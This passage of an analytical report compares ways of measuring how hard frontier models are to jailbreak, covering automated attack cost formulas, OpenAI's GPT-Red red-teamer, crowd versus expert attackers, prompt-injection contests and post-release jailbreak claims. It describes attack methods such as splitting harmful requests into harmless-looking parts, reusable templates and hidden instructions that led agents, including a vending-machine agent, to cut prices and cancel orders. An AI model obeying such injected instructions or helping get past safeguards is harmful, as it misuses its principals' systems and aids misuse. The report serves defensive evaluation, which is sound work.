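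Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero, so the results also cannot show which is harder to break. Automated searches that adapt to a model's replies have found universal jailbreaks of strongly defended systems, so a better attacker might succeed more often against one model than the other.

The program that judged the replies probably undercounted jailbreaks. It missed 24% of the replies that human reviewers considered real jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fall below the 75% threshold. This may be one reason the random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any model. The program still detected some, since the expert's list produced ten against the older Grok 4.3.

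### Putting a price on automated search

FAR.AI's cost estimates assume an attacker who goes through combinations in random order, with a quick test to decide which ones get a full test. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

cost = c × [K₁ + s × (K₂ − K₁)] × (V / W) × D

- c is the average price of one attempt.
- K₁ is the number of requests in the quick test (8), and K₂ is the number in the full test (103).
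- s is the average chance that a combination passes the quick test.
- V is the number of combinations in the experiment, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests.
- D is a correction for near-duplicates, and is at least 1.

The bracketed term is the average number of attempts per combination. V/W is the average number of combinations the attacker must try before one passes both tests. D raises the total when the successful combinations share most of their components, because they represent fewer independent weaknesses.

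In an invented example, an attempt costs two cents and one combination in ten passes the quick test. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 100 passes both tests, finding it takes about 1,750 attempts, or $35. If D is 1.5, the estimate is about $53.

The formula gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives lower figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The amount also depends on the attacker's method, as the median for Grok rises from $164 to $925 without the quick test. Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, under every set of assumptions that FAR.AI tried.

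If no combination succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then replaces W with −ln(0.05), about 3, the same 95% limit it applied to bounties with no universal jailbreak. With 1,000 combinations, this means trying at least about 330 on average. The lower limit of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from this calculation.

The published limit is hard to reconcile with the formula, though, because it is $14,200 whether or not the attacker uses the quick test. If nearly every combination failed that test, the attacker would make about 8 attempts per combination instead of 103, and the limit should fall to around $1,100. FAR.AI seems to have included the cost of nearly the full test for every combination, which would overstate the cost to an attacker who uses the quick test.

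Both amounts apply only to someone who already has FAR.AI's software and chooses at random from these 67 components. They exclude the labour of building the software, and a skilled person might need to spend less. FAR.AI describes the figures as a relative comparison for attackers without its tools, not an absolute price.

### A trained attacker

By mid-2026, at least one program far outperformed typical contestants. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer that succeeded in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, a 2025 model.

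*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the accompanying paper, explains how the program learned to attack. During training, the program earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As those models improved, the program had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

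OpenAI has argued that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind this training, closely reflects how adaptive human attackers behave. In both cases, the attacker tries something, learns from the result and repeats what works. A separate experiment by Wallace and colleagues provides some support for the value of feedback. An attacker that could see its earlier results succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent tries, especially with larger budgets. But learning in a similar way does not mean succeeding equally often, and a program that scores 84% where people score 13% does not reproduce the human success rate.

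The 13% figure for human attackers is also ambiguous. The scenarios came from the contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, where 464 people made 271,588 attempts across 41 scenarios and 13 models. OpenAI presents the 13% as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. The share of scenarios that at least one person broke is therefore probably a different figure, and could be much higher.

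OpenAI's 13% looks more like a success rate per attack than a result for the whole group. It is close to the contest's success rate per submission, which was 12.8% across all 13 models, compared with 3.2% per attempt. Contestants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. OpenAI's figure is for a single model, however, and may have a different basis.

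Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without the special training. It did about as well as the human average when it wrote one attack without access to the target, and much better when it had access. People in the contest could test their attacks too, so their average probably reflects many casual efforts as well as the work of a few skilled contestants. GPT-Red may also have had more information than the contestants, because its tools could return scores from automated judges and the probabilities the target gave to different words.

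The comparison is good evidence that GPT-Red outperforms the average attack from an open contest, but not that it outperforms the best contestants or all of them together. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that GPT-Red is not always better than human red-teamers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not produce.

GPT-Red can also work outside the contest. It practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new product worth at least $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. A human attacker could use the same approach, but the test covered only one system, and no person attempted the same task for comparison.

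OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red now succeeds against that model less than 4% of the time. None of the old human attacks still work, and the one that appeared to succeed had been graded incorrectly. So replaying people's past attacks can't stand in for people either, because a test using only those attacks would have missed the weaknesses that GPT-Red still found.

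GPT-Red's own low success rate is also less informative than it was before the training, because a model trained to resist a particular attacker may have learned to resist only that attacker's usual methods. Wallace and colleagues partly checked for this by keeping some of the strongest attacks and whole types of task out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Attacks on GPT-5.6 by new people would be a more independent check.

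### What automation reproduces, and how to find out more

Automated attacks do not succeed at the same rate as people. People were 20 to 65 percentage points ahead of automated attacks in 2024, the best individual was six points ahead of an automated search in 2025, and GPT-Red was 71 points ahead of the human average in 2026. The tasks and the groups of people differed, so these figures don't measure progress precisely. But the gaps vary too much for any fixed conversion from a program's success rate to a human one.

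The evidence on rankings is more encouraging. People and programs agreed on the order of three defences in 2024 and on the hardest model in the 2025 contest, and random and expert choices agreed about the weak models in FAR.AI's test. But some of the differences in each case were large. Developers more often need to know whether a new safeguard is slightly better than the last one, and none of these studies shows that people and programs would agree about that.

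A matched experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would choose perhaps a dozen combinations of models and safeguards, including some that differ only slightly, and randomly assign each person to one of them. Each person would have an hour and receive a fixed payment for staying, with no bonus for short prompts. The program would run once from scratch for each person, with the same goals, feedback and knowledge of the safeguards. Reviewers would judge the replies without knowing who or what had written the attack.

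Randomly assigning each person to either an undefended or a defended model would prevent people from reusing an attack that worked on the first against the second. Matching the number of automated runs to the number of people would make it fair to compare averages, best results and pooled success. The researchers would record queries, minutes and dollars for both sides, since a program could match people on one of these measures and not the others.

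If people break one target 50% of the time and another 70% of the time, a study would need about 90 people per target for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one hour per person, testing twelve targets would take about 1,080 hours, close to the estimated 1,000 hours that participants spent on Anthropic's bounty for Claude Fable 5. Detecting smaller differences would take many more people, and testing the best-defended models would take experts working for days, because nearly everyone would fail to break them in an hour.

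The researchers could then use half of the targets to work out how the program's results relate to people's, and the other half to check whether that relationship predicts the human results. If it did, developers could run the program on every new version of a model and recruit people only occasionally. They would still have to repeat the human tests whenever the program changed or they trained a model against it.

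## Which people to model: the typical contestant, the expert or the crowd

In tests with human attackers, the result depends on who takes part and how their efforts are combined. A safeguard that stops almost every volunteer may delay a specialist by only a day. If hundreds of people attack it at once, one of them may break it within hours.

### From one attacker to a group

Suppose attacker i has a chance pᵢ of succeeding within a fixed time, and the attackers work independently. The chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

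pooled success = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ means multiplying over all the attackers. Adding people can only raise this figure, and the strongest attackers matter most. If one person has a 90% chance, pooled success is at least 90%, however weak the others are.

A similar calculation gives the time to the group's first success. Suppose attacker i needs mᵢ hours on average, and the times are exponential, so that the chance of success in the next hour never changes. The chance that this attacker is still unsuccessful after t hours is e^(−t/mᵢ). Multiplying these chances for the whole group gives another exponential, with a mean of

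average time to first success = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/mₙ).

Each term 1/mᵢ is one attacker's rate of success per hour. An attacker's share of the total rate is the chance that they succeed first.

Suppose 300 people attack a model. Three are experts who each need 10 hours on average to jailbreak it, and the other 297 each need 10,000. The experts contribute 3/10 = 0.3 successes per hour and everyone else contributes 297/10,000 = 0.0297, so the total rate is 0.3297, and 91% of it comes from the experts. If all 300 work at the same time, the first success comes after about three hours on average.

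The group has by then worked about 910 hours in total. For the same safeguard, one tester could report 910 hours of red-teaming before the first jailbreak, and another could report that an expert needs 10 hours. So the thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties and the seven hours of the UK AI Security Institute's expert are not enough to show that one system was harder to break.

| Group | Average hours to first success, working in parallel | Total hours worked per success |
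|---|---|---|
| 3 experts and 297 others | 3.0 | 910 |
| 3 experts alone | 3.3 | 10 |
| 297 others alone | 34 | 10,000 |
| 3 experts and 597 others | 2.8 | 1,670 |

Dividing the total hours by the number of successes gives 910 hours per success, a figure that fits nobody in the group. The experts are about 90 times faster than that, and everyone else is 11 times slower. Recruiting 300 more unskilled people makes the safeguard look almost twice as strong by this measure, even though the first success comes slightly sooner.

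The result also depends heavily on who takes part. If all 300 people work for ten hours each, the chance that nobody succeeds is about 4%. If the three experts are absent, it is 74%. The company would then probably report, accurately, almost 3,000 hours without a jailbreak.

Averaging people's chances of success also hides the experts. Within ten hours, each expert has a 63% chance and each other person has a 0.1% chance, which averages 0.73%. If all 300 people had that average chance, pooled success would be 89%, but with the actual mix it is 96%. For any given average, pooled success is higher when people's chances differ than when they are equal.

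The formula breaks down for very large groups. With 300,000 attackers in the same proportions, it gives an average of 11 seconds to the first success, barely enough time to read a reply. Real attackers need some minimum time to learn about the target, and adding people cannot bring the first success below the fastest member's minimum. The attackers may also not be independent. If they all start with the same well-known tricks, they will tend to fail together, and extra people will help less than the formula predicts.

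### How unequal contestants are

Contests and games give some idea of how much real attackers differ. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an early contest in which more than 2,800 people tried to make three models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has run larger contests against AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one held in March and April 2025, with 22 models and 44 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers a smaller contest held later that year, in which contestants hid instructions in material the agents would read.

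| Contest or game | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | 2,800 | 600,000 | about 210 | 7.7% while exploring |
| Gandalf, late 2024 | 15,448 | 279,675 | 18 | – |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase, 2024–25 | 621 | 370,724 | about 600 | under 1% |
| Gray Swan agents, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 | 3.4% |
| Gray Swan hidden instructions, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | about 590 | 3.2% |

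Casual players randomly sampled from the password game Gandalf, who were offered no prize, made far fewer attempts than people competing for money. The averages for the other contests don't describe a typical contestant. For example, in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, the top 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others.

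Those 50 people were not necessarily experts. The 50 with the most successes also accounted for about 88% of all successes. If the two groups were the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and differed in their persistence. The published figures don't show whether they were the same people.

The difficulty of the task also affects how unequal people look. In the ten-day contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, 287 of the 504 people who registered solved nothing and 72 solved all eleven challenges. In the standard version of Gandalf, Pfister and colleagues found that 89.3% of players passed the first level, 62.4% the second, 24.4% all three of the middle levels and 0.7% the last. As safeguards improve, a test's result therefore depends on fewer of its participants.

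Even that 0.7% partly reflects who kept playing. Only about 3% of the players who passed the middle levels also passed the last one. Most of those who qualified probably never started it, since sessions on that level succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 22% against GPT-4, though never against GPT-4o-mini.

The few capable attackers are hard to find because their qualifications may not identify them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the company's first contest, in 2024, people broke some open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants usually broke them within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill, and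 that fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

### What each way of counting shows

Pooled success can't distinguish between models once a crowd is large enough to break all of them in every scenario. In the spring 2025 contest, participants made all 22 models misbehave in every way the organisers had specified, so pooled success was 100% for each. In the late-2025 contest, pooled success still distinguished between some models. Contestants broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 0.5% of the time against Claude. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, so differences in crowd size probably don't explain the gap.

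Success per attempt depends on whether people were testing prompts or submitting them for scoring. HackAPrompt's contestants succeeded with 7.7% of the prompts they tested and 83.2% of those they submitted. The second figure is high because people mostly submitted prompts they already knew would work.

*LLMail-Inject*, on Microsoft's email contest, treats success per submission as a mix of a defence's difficulty and the effort teams chose to put into beating it. It therefore prefers the share of teams that eventually beat a defence, which counts each team once. On the level where 60% of teams beat the text classifier, only 17% beat all the defences combined. Both figures are far above the contest's success rate per submission.

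*LLMail-Inject* also shows how practice can distort submission counts. Teams that beat the text classifier made an average of 157 submissions before succeeding on level 1, but only 46 to 55 on each of the other three levels. They may have developed a method on the first level and reused it on the rest. But level 1 was also unexpectedly the hardest when GPT-4o-mini read the emails, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

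### When one person's method becomes everyone's

The calculations so far assume that people work alone. Suppose instead that the first of the 300 attackers to succeed posts the method online, and that copying it takes ten minutes. The first success comes after about three hours, so the typical attacker only has to wait that long for the post and then spend ten minutes copying the method, even if they would have needed 10,000 hours alone.

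This matters only if a method that works for one person also works for others. Gray Swan tested this after its spring 2025 contest by replaying a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models. A single query broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest.

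These curves describe an attacker who already has a library of working attacks, although they look like the ASR at k from earlier sections. The contestants who built that library succeeded on only 3.4% of their attempts. The curves therefore greatly understate the effort a newcomer needs, but they are about right for someone with access to the library.

Some attacks need almost no adaptation. With one template from the same contest, an attacker only had to replace the harmful request. The template worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the late-2025 contest, a single contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

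Attacks that break well-defended models are especially worth copying. Gray Swan replayed 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 on each of the other models in the contest, and they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An expert who breaks the hardest model may therefore supply other attackers with attacks that work on easier ones.

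A copied attack does not always work, even on the model it first broke. When Gray Swan reran attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded. An attack that works half the time takes two tries on average, so if each try takes a minute or two, copying it takes a few minutes. None of these contests timed anyone copying an attack. The closest measurement is the ten minutes in the UK AI Security Institute's first test, where the weakness was already public.

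Old attacks can also be useful against newer models. The *LLMail-Inject* organisers replayed contest emails on models that had not been in the contest, and 58% worked on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5. They then had another model write 500 new attacks from a catalogue of past successes, without any feedback from the targets. Ninety succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2, which is still one success for every 50 prompts, with very little human work. However, an attack counted as a success in these tests whenever the model tried to send the email, and it did not have to get past a separate filter.

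Defenders can try to block copied attacks. In its second phase, *LLMail-Inject* blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. Nobody in that phase beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini, but the organisers had also strengthened several other defences, so it is unclear how much the blocking contributed.

Similar attacks don't prove copying, since people can have the same idea. Several HackAPrompt teams, for example, found the same two-token attack. The online game *Tensor Trust* (2023) offers a better way to tell the two apart, because researchers can compare what players did before and after a particular text reached them. Players protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tried to get the model to let them into other players' accounts. They could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked, and the designers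 expected them to reuse the successful ones. *What Victims Take Away* explains that this attack history was the only place in the game where players could read each other's attacks, since the public feed showed only account names and amounts.

### How much effort ordinary users make

Most people who try to get round a chatbot's safeguards are not in a contest, and they probably put in little effort. Even people who chose to play Gandalf, a game about attacking a model, averaged roughly 40 messages and 13 minutes. By early 2025, more than a million players had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses and spent a total of more than 25 years on the game.

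Students show similarly little persistence with any one approach. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack a small Italian language model. The students held 1,364 conversations, or about 28 each, averaging three adversarial prompts per conversation. They typically started a new conversation about every four minutes, because they had succeeded, given up or moved to another task.

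Crucible users also made few queries, with a median of 18 per user. None of these three groups is a sample of ordinary chatbot users, but all suggest that a typical attacker spends minutes or perhaps an hour or two on the problem and sends dozens of messages at most.

Through online communities, such people can use jailbreaks that took others much more effort to develop. Schulhoff and colleagues cite a public website that collected jailbreaks and a study by Shen and colleagues, who examined 6,387 prompts from four online platforms over six months in 2023 to characterise jailbreaks. Collections like these show that people share methods. But they mostly contain finished prompts, so they can't show how long the author worked, how many other people failed or how many readers used the result.

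Ordinary chat logs could fill some of that gap, because they include refusals and abandoned attempts. But a researcher would need to link conversations by the same person, because otherwise someone who fails once in each of ten chats would look like ten people who each gave up after one try.

### How contests differ from real attacks

Nearly all the contests above involve prompt injection, secrets planted for the game or actions by an agent. The attacker in these contests usually wants one short, definite result, whereas someone seeking help with a weapon needs many long answers, all of them correct. Success rates also vary widely with the type of attack. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, hidden instructions made an agent take a forbidden action in 36.8% of sessions, while direct requests for forbidden content, including scams and malicious code, succeeded in 4.8%. Detailed weapons advice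 may well be harder to get than that content. Contest success rates should therefore not go into a safety case about weapons.

Contestants also know when they have won. Gandalf players move to the next level when they enter the correct password, and *LLMail-Inject* showed contestants which parts of the goal each email had achieved. Like the automatic grader in Anthropic's demo, this feedback makes it easier to improve an attack.

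Some contests give attackers other advantages. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, attackers could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their instructions, and knew which action they had to make it take. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any additional filters. Gray Swan therefore treats its results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

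Most contests don't penalise failed attempts, whereas a real provider may ban an attacker's account. Pfister and colleagues estimated the effect of a simple ban on attacks that had got past all of their separate defences. Ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75% of these attacks. But the players who wrote them had no reason to avoid being flagged, and a real attacker might be more careful. Bans also affect legitimate users. The same combined defence blocked between 26% and 42% of harmless requests that the researchers had written to look suspicious.

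These differences make jailbreaking easier in a contest than in a real crime, but differences in motivation could make it harder or easier. Prize money averaged about $86 per participant in both of Gray Swan's contests, but it was not shared equally. A criminal group might pay a specialist far more, while most casual users expect no money and soon stop. Contestants are also volunteers, so, as with the bounties, people with valuable methods may stay away.

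Scoring rules influence where contestants put their effort. HackAPrompt gave double points for beating ChatGPT and a separate prize for the best entry using FlanT5-XXL. Contestants sent about five times as many prompts to ChatGPT, and four times as many to FlanT5-XXL, as they sent to GPT-3. The organisers had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, partly because it was the default. The rules also penalised long prompts, and the average length fell as the deadline approached. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest rewarded speed and the number of successes, which encourages people to reuse a working attack on as many targets as possible.

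A contest is better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it. If 400 volunteers find a weakness, it exists, and people with stronger motives could find it too. The volunteers' average number of attempts is much weaker evidence of how long a criminal would keep trying.

### Matching the attacker to the decision

The right attacker to model depends on how the harm adds up. If each success does similar, limited damage, a company should care about the expected number of successes, which is the sum of the individual chances, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. If one success could do most of the damage, it should care about pooled success. In the example with 300 people working for ten hours, the expected number of successes is 2.2 and pooled success is 96%. If every attacker copied a published method that worked half the time, the expected number would rise to 150, but pooled success could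 rise only from 96% to at most 100%.

| Decision | Attacker to model | Most useful figure |
|---|---|---|
| How to limit everyday misuse of a chatbot | Typical user, including those who soon give up | Share of users who succeed |
| Whether safeguards would stop a long, secret weapons project | Skilled specialist | Range of experts' hours, including the fastest |
| When to expect a public jailbreak after release | Crowd | Time to first success in a group of realistic size |
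| How quickly to fix a published jailbreak | Someone copying it | Minutes to a useful answer |

Developers sometimes need more than one row. A terrorist with no technical skill belongs in the first row until a jailbreak becomes public, and in the last row after that. A safety case for this attacker has to combine the crowd's time to find a method, the chance that someone shares it, and the time before the developer blocks it. Using a typical contestant's own success rate would make the safeguards look much too strong.

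For prompt injection against a widely used agent, it is usually better to model the crowd, even if attackers don't share what they find, because one successful attacker can reach many customers.

The crowd is also the hardest attacker to estimate. A contest with 464 people may include nobody as capable as the best few among a chatbot's millions of users. Testers could draw random groups of 10, 50 and 200 people from their records and report how the time to first success changes with group size. If that time is still falling quickly at the largest size, the real crowd will probably be faster than the contestants.

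Some of the records needed for this already exist. *Tensor Trust* and *LLMail-Inject* both released player or team identifiers with the time of each attack, so researchers can follow an attacker's progress. HackAPrompt's exploratory prompts are anonymous, so nobody can tell one persistent contestant from many casual ones. Companies that run bounties hold the most useful records of attempts to extract dangerous knowledge, and they could publish each participant's hours, successes and failures without releasing any prompts.

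Repeated contests could separate skill from luck and persistence. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its hidden-instruction contest in early 2026 and again in April, June, July and August. In October it opened a larger one with $300,000 in prizes. If the same people lead every round, even after allowing for how many attempts they make, the result depends on whether a small group of experts takes part. A large crowd with moderate skill would be the better model if the leaders keep changing.

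To measure how much time copying saves, researchers could give a random half of a group a jailbreak that is already public, have the other half work without it, and time how long each person takes to get a first useful answer. Providers could then search their logs for known jailbreaks and count how many attackers copied a method and how many developed their own. Researchers could use that proportion to decide how much weight to give the hours an expert spends relative to the minutes a copier spends.

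## Whether the measures agree and predict events after release

Developers could use the cheapest measure if all of them ranked models in the same order, and they would have good reason to trust a measure that predicted which models people would break after release. There is little evidence on either point, because few models have been tested in more than one way and companies publish little about what happens afterwards.

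### Three models under three kinds of attack

The table compares three 2026 models. The first column of results comes from FAR.AI, the second from each model's own developer, and the third from UK AISI.

| Model | Fixed combinations of known jailbreaks | Automated attacks | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks | Single-message jailbreak within a few hours, partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |
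| Claude Opus 4.8 | No universal jailbreak | Completed 57% of short hacking tasks | No figure for its normal safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak | Best jailbreak found completed 0% of tasks after fixes | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

FAR.AI's test cannot distinguish between the three models, but Opus 4.8 was far easier to misuse than Fable 5 in tests with Anthropic's automated attacker. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, this attacker can take up to 400 turns and, unlike FAR.AI's fixed attacks, can go back or start again when a safeguard blocks it.

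The results for GPT-5.6 Sol conflict more sharply. OpenAI tested its best automatically discovered jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve reproducing known software vulnerabilities. With the jailbreak, the model completed 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. UK AISI still broke the model in every round, although a developer with only the CyberGym result might have expected a specialist to struggle.

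However, the tests differ in almost every respect:

- **Version.** Anthropic and UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before its June release. FAR.AI's results date from mid-July, after Anthropic had added a classifier. UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds while OpenAI was still fixing it.
- **Subject.** FAR.AI covered weapons and cybersecurity. The other two columns cover only cybersecurity.
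- **Success.** FAR.AI required answers to more than 75% of the requests in a subject. Anthropic counted completed tasks, some of them simple and with legitimate uses, and OpenAI used different tasks. UK AISI described what its jailbreaks could do without giving a success rate.
- **Access.** OpenAI let UK AISI's testers see how its classifiers labelled each message, which a real attacker could not do.

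UK AISI also warned that its Fable 5 times do not measure how robust the model is compared with others, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The table therefore cannot show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. A correlation between the columns would be meaningless with only three models, and it would be undefined for FAR.AI's column because all three have the same score. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each have a success rate and a cost per jailbreak, but FAR.AI calculated both measures from the same attacks, so they are bound to agree.

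One comparison avoids most of these problems. Anthropic gave the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards to UK AISI and another outside tester. The second tester sent harmful single-message requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. UK AISI found a jailbreak for single-message requests within a few hours, so an ASR of zero with public jailbreaks doesn't rule out a weakness that an expert can find quickly.

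### A closer comparison on prompt injection

Anthropic also tested three of its models against the same prompt injections, which makes the measures easier to compare. One of the three is Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The library test used attacks from Gray Swan's contests that had worked on several models. The adaptive test gave Shade, a Gray Swan program, 200 attempts per scenario. Shade had already improved its attacks on the same scenarios against earlier models. All three models could reason before answering.

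| Model | Library, ASR at 1 | Library, ASR at 100 | Shade on coding, success per attempt | Shade on coding, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |

With one attempt, the models look identical. With 100 attempts, the library and Shade both do best against Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 does better than Mythos Preview in the library test and worse against Shade. The library test had only 19 scenarios, so the gap of 1.3 percentage points between these two models equals about a quarter of one scenario. The gap in the Shade test, eight scenarios in 40, is much less likely to be chance.

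Two measures can disagree about the same set of attacks. When Anthropic added further safeguards to Mythos 5, Shade's success rate per attempt fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios it broke rose from 8 to 11. In each of the extra scenarios, one attempt in 200 succeeded. Anthropic found that the rise could easily be due to chance. Still, a developer who chose a measure after seeing the results could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

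These results suggest that measures often agree about large differences between models and disagree about small ones, as in the comparisons between people and programs. An exception is the Opus 4.8 result, which shows that a test with fixed attacks can miss a large difference if the attacks are too weak to break either model.

### What happened to Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It expected the model's cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not claim they were perfect. This is one of the few public forecasts of how much effort it will take to break a safeguard.

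The first claim of a jailbreak came almost immediately. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. It added that persuading the model to continue after a refusal does not disable the separate classifiers.

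Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the other answers may have come from Opus 4.8. But Anthropic has an interest in denying a jailbreak, and the screenshots don't establish whether anyone obtained dangerous help. A study of jailbreaks after release should record this jailbreak as unconfirmed.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says that jailbreaking looks very easy in social media posts and hard in some company papers, partly because defences vary so much by subject. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), in which an automated attack succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, covered ten categories of harm, so the model could still have strong safeguards against hacking or weapons.

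Anthropic has confirmed that the Amazon researchers whose report led to the suspension bypassed a safeguard, but most of the public evidence also comes from the company. Anthropic said in its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic later explained that it suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality quickly.

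By 30 June, Anthropic had reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model it tested could write the same code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. On Anthropic's account, attackers could get everything the bypass gave them from other models.

Tests before release had shown signs of this kind of weakness. Participants in the public bounty had found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, and UK AISI had made progress on longer ones. We don't know how many hours the Amazon researchers worked, so we can't infer much about the effort required from the three days between release and suspension.

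Quartz (2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that testers spent thousands of hours on the new models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That total is a poor predictor of when someone would find a narrow one. Bounty participants also spent most of their 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. The private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

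Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on 30 June. This is consistent with the earlier tests, but it is weak evidence that those tests predicted well, because the public had had access to the model for only three of the 21 days since its release. No measure of robustness could have predicted the suspension, which depended on how the government judged a narrow finding.

### What happened to GPT-5.6 Sol

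Mascellino (2026) reported on 29 June, in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, that OpenAI had first given GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of vetted users at the US government's request. OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. Four private red-teaming organisations had been testing the model since 3 June, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before the launch.

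UK AISI also found its universal jailbreaks before the launch, and it predicted that more testing would uncover similar ones. In August, AI Frontiers cited a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. That description matches UK AISI's findings, so it may refer to them rather than a new jailbreak. If so, counting it as an event after release would use the same result as both the prediction and the outcome.

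Checking UK AISI's prediction also requires knowing which version of the model a report is about. OpenAI published updates on GPT-5.6 in August, so a later report that names only "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not be about the system UK AISI tested.

### What real offenders do

Developers' misuse reports offer some evidence about people trying to cause harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent in attacks on about 30 organisations. The group split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be doing defensive testing for a security firm. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its model had refused direct requests for malicious software from Russian-speaking criminals, who instead asked for pieces of code that looked harmless separately.

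These offenders rephrased their requests and split them into parts. A test that sends openly harmful requests and scores each answer separately could miss such attacks, because each answer may look harmless on its own. Other offenders seem to use more recognisable jailbreaks. AI Frontiers cites reports of jailbreaking by Russian cybercriminals and training that Boko Haram reportedly gives its members.

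Moving to a weaker model is harder to detect. A company can see that an account has stopped sending requests after several refusals, but not whether its owner gave up or went to a competitor. FAR.AI suggests that attackers may try different models to find an easier target, but doesn't measure how often they do. With Fable 5, the move is automatic because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifiers block. An attacker doesn't need to jailbreak Fable 5 if Opus 4.8 can do the task and the attacker can get past its weaker safeguards.

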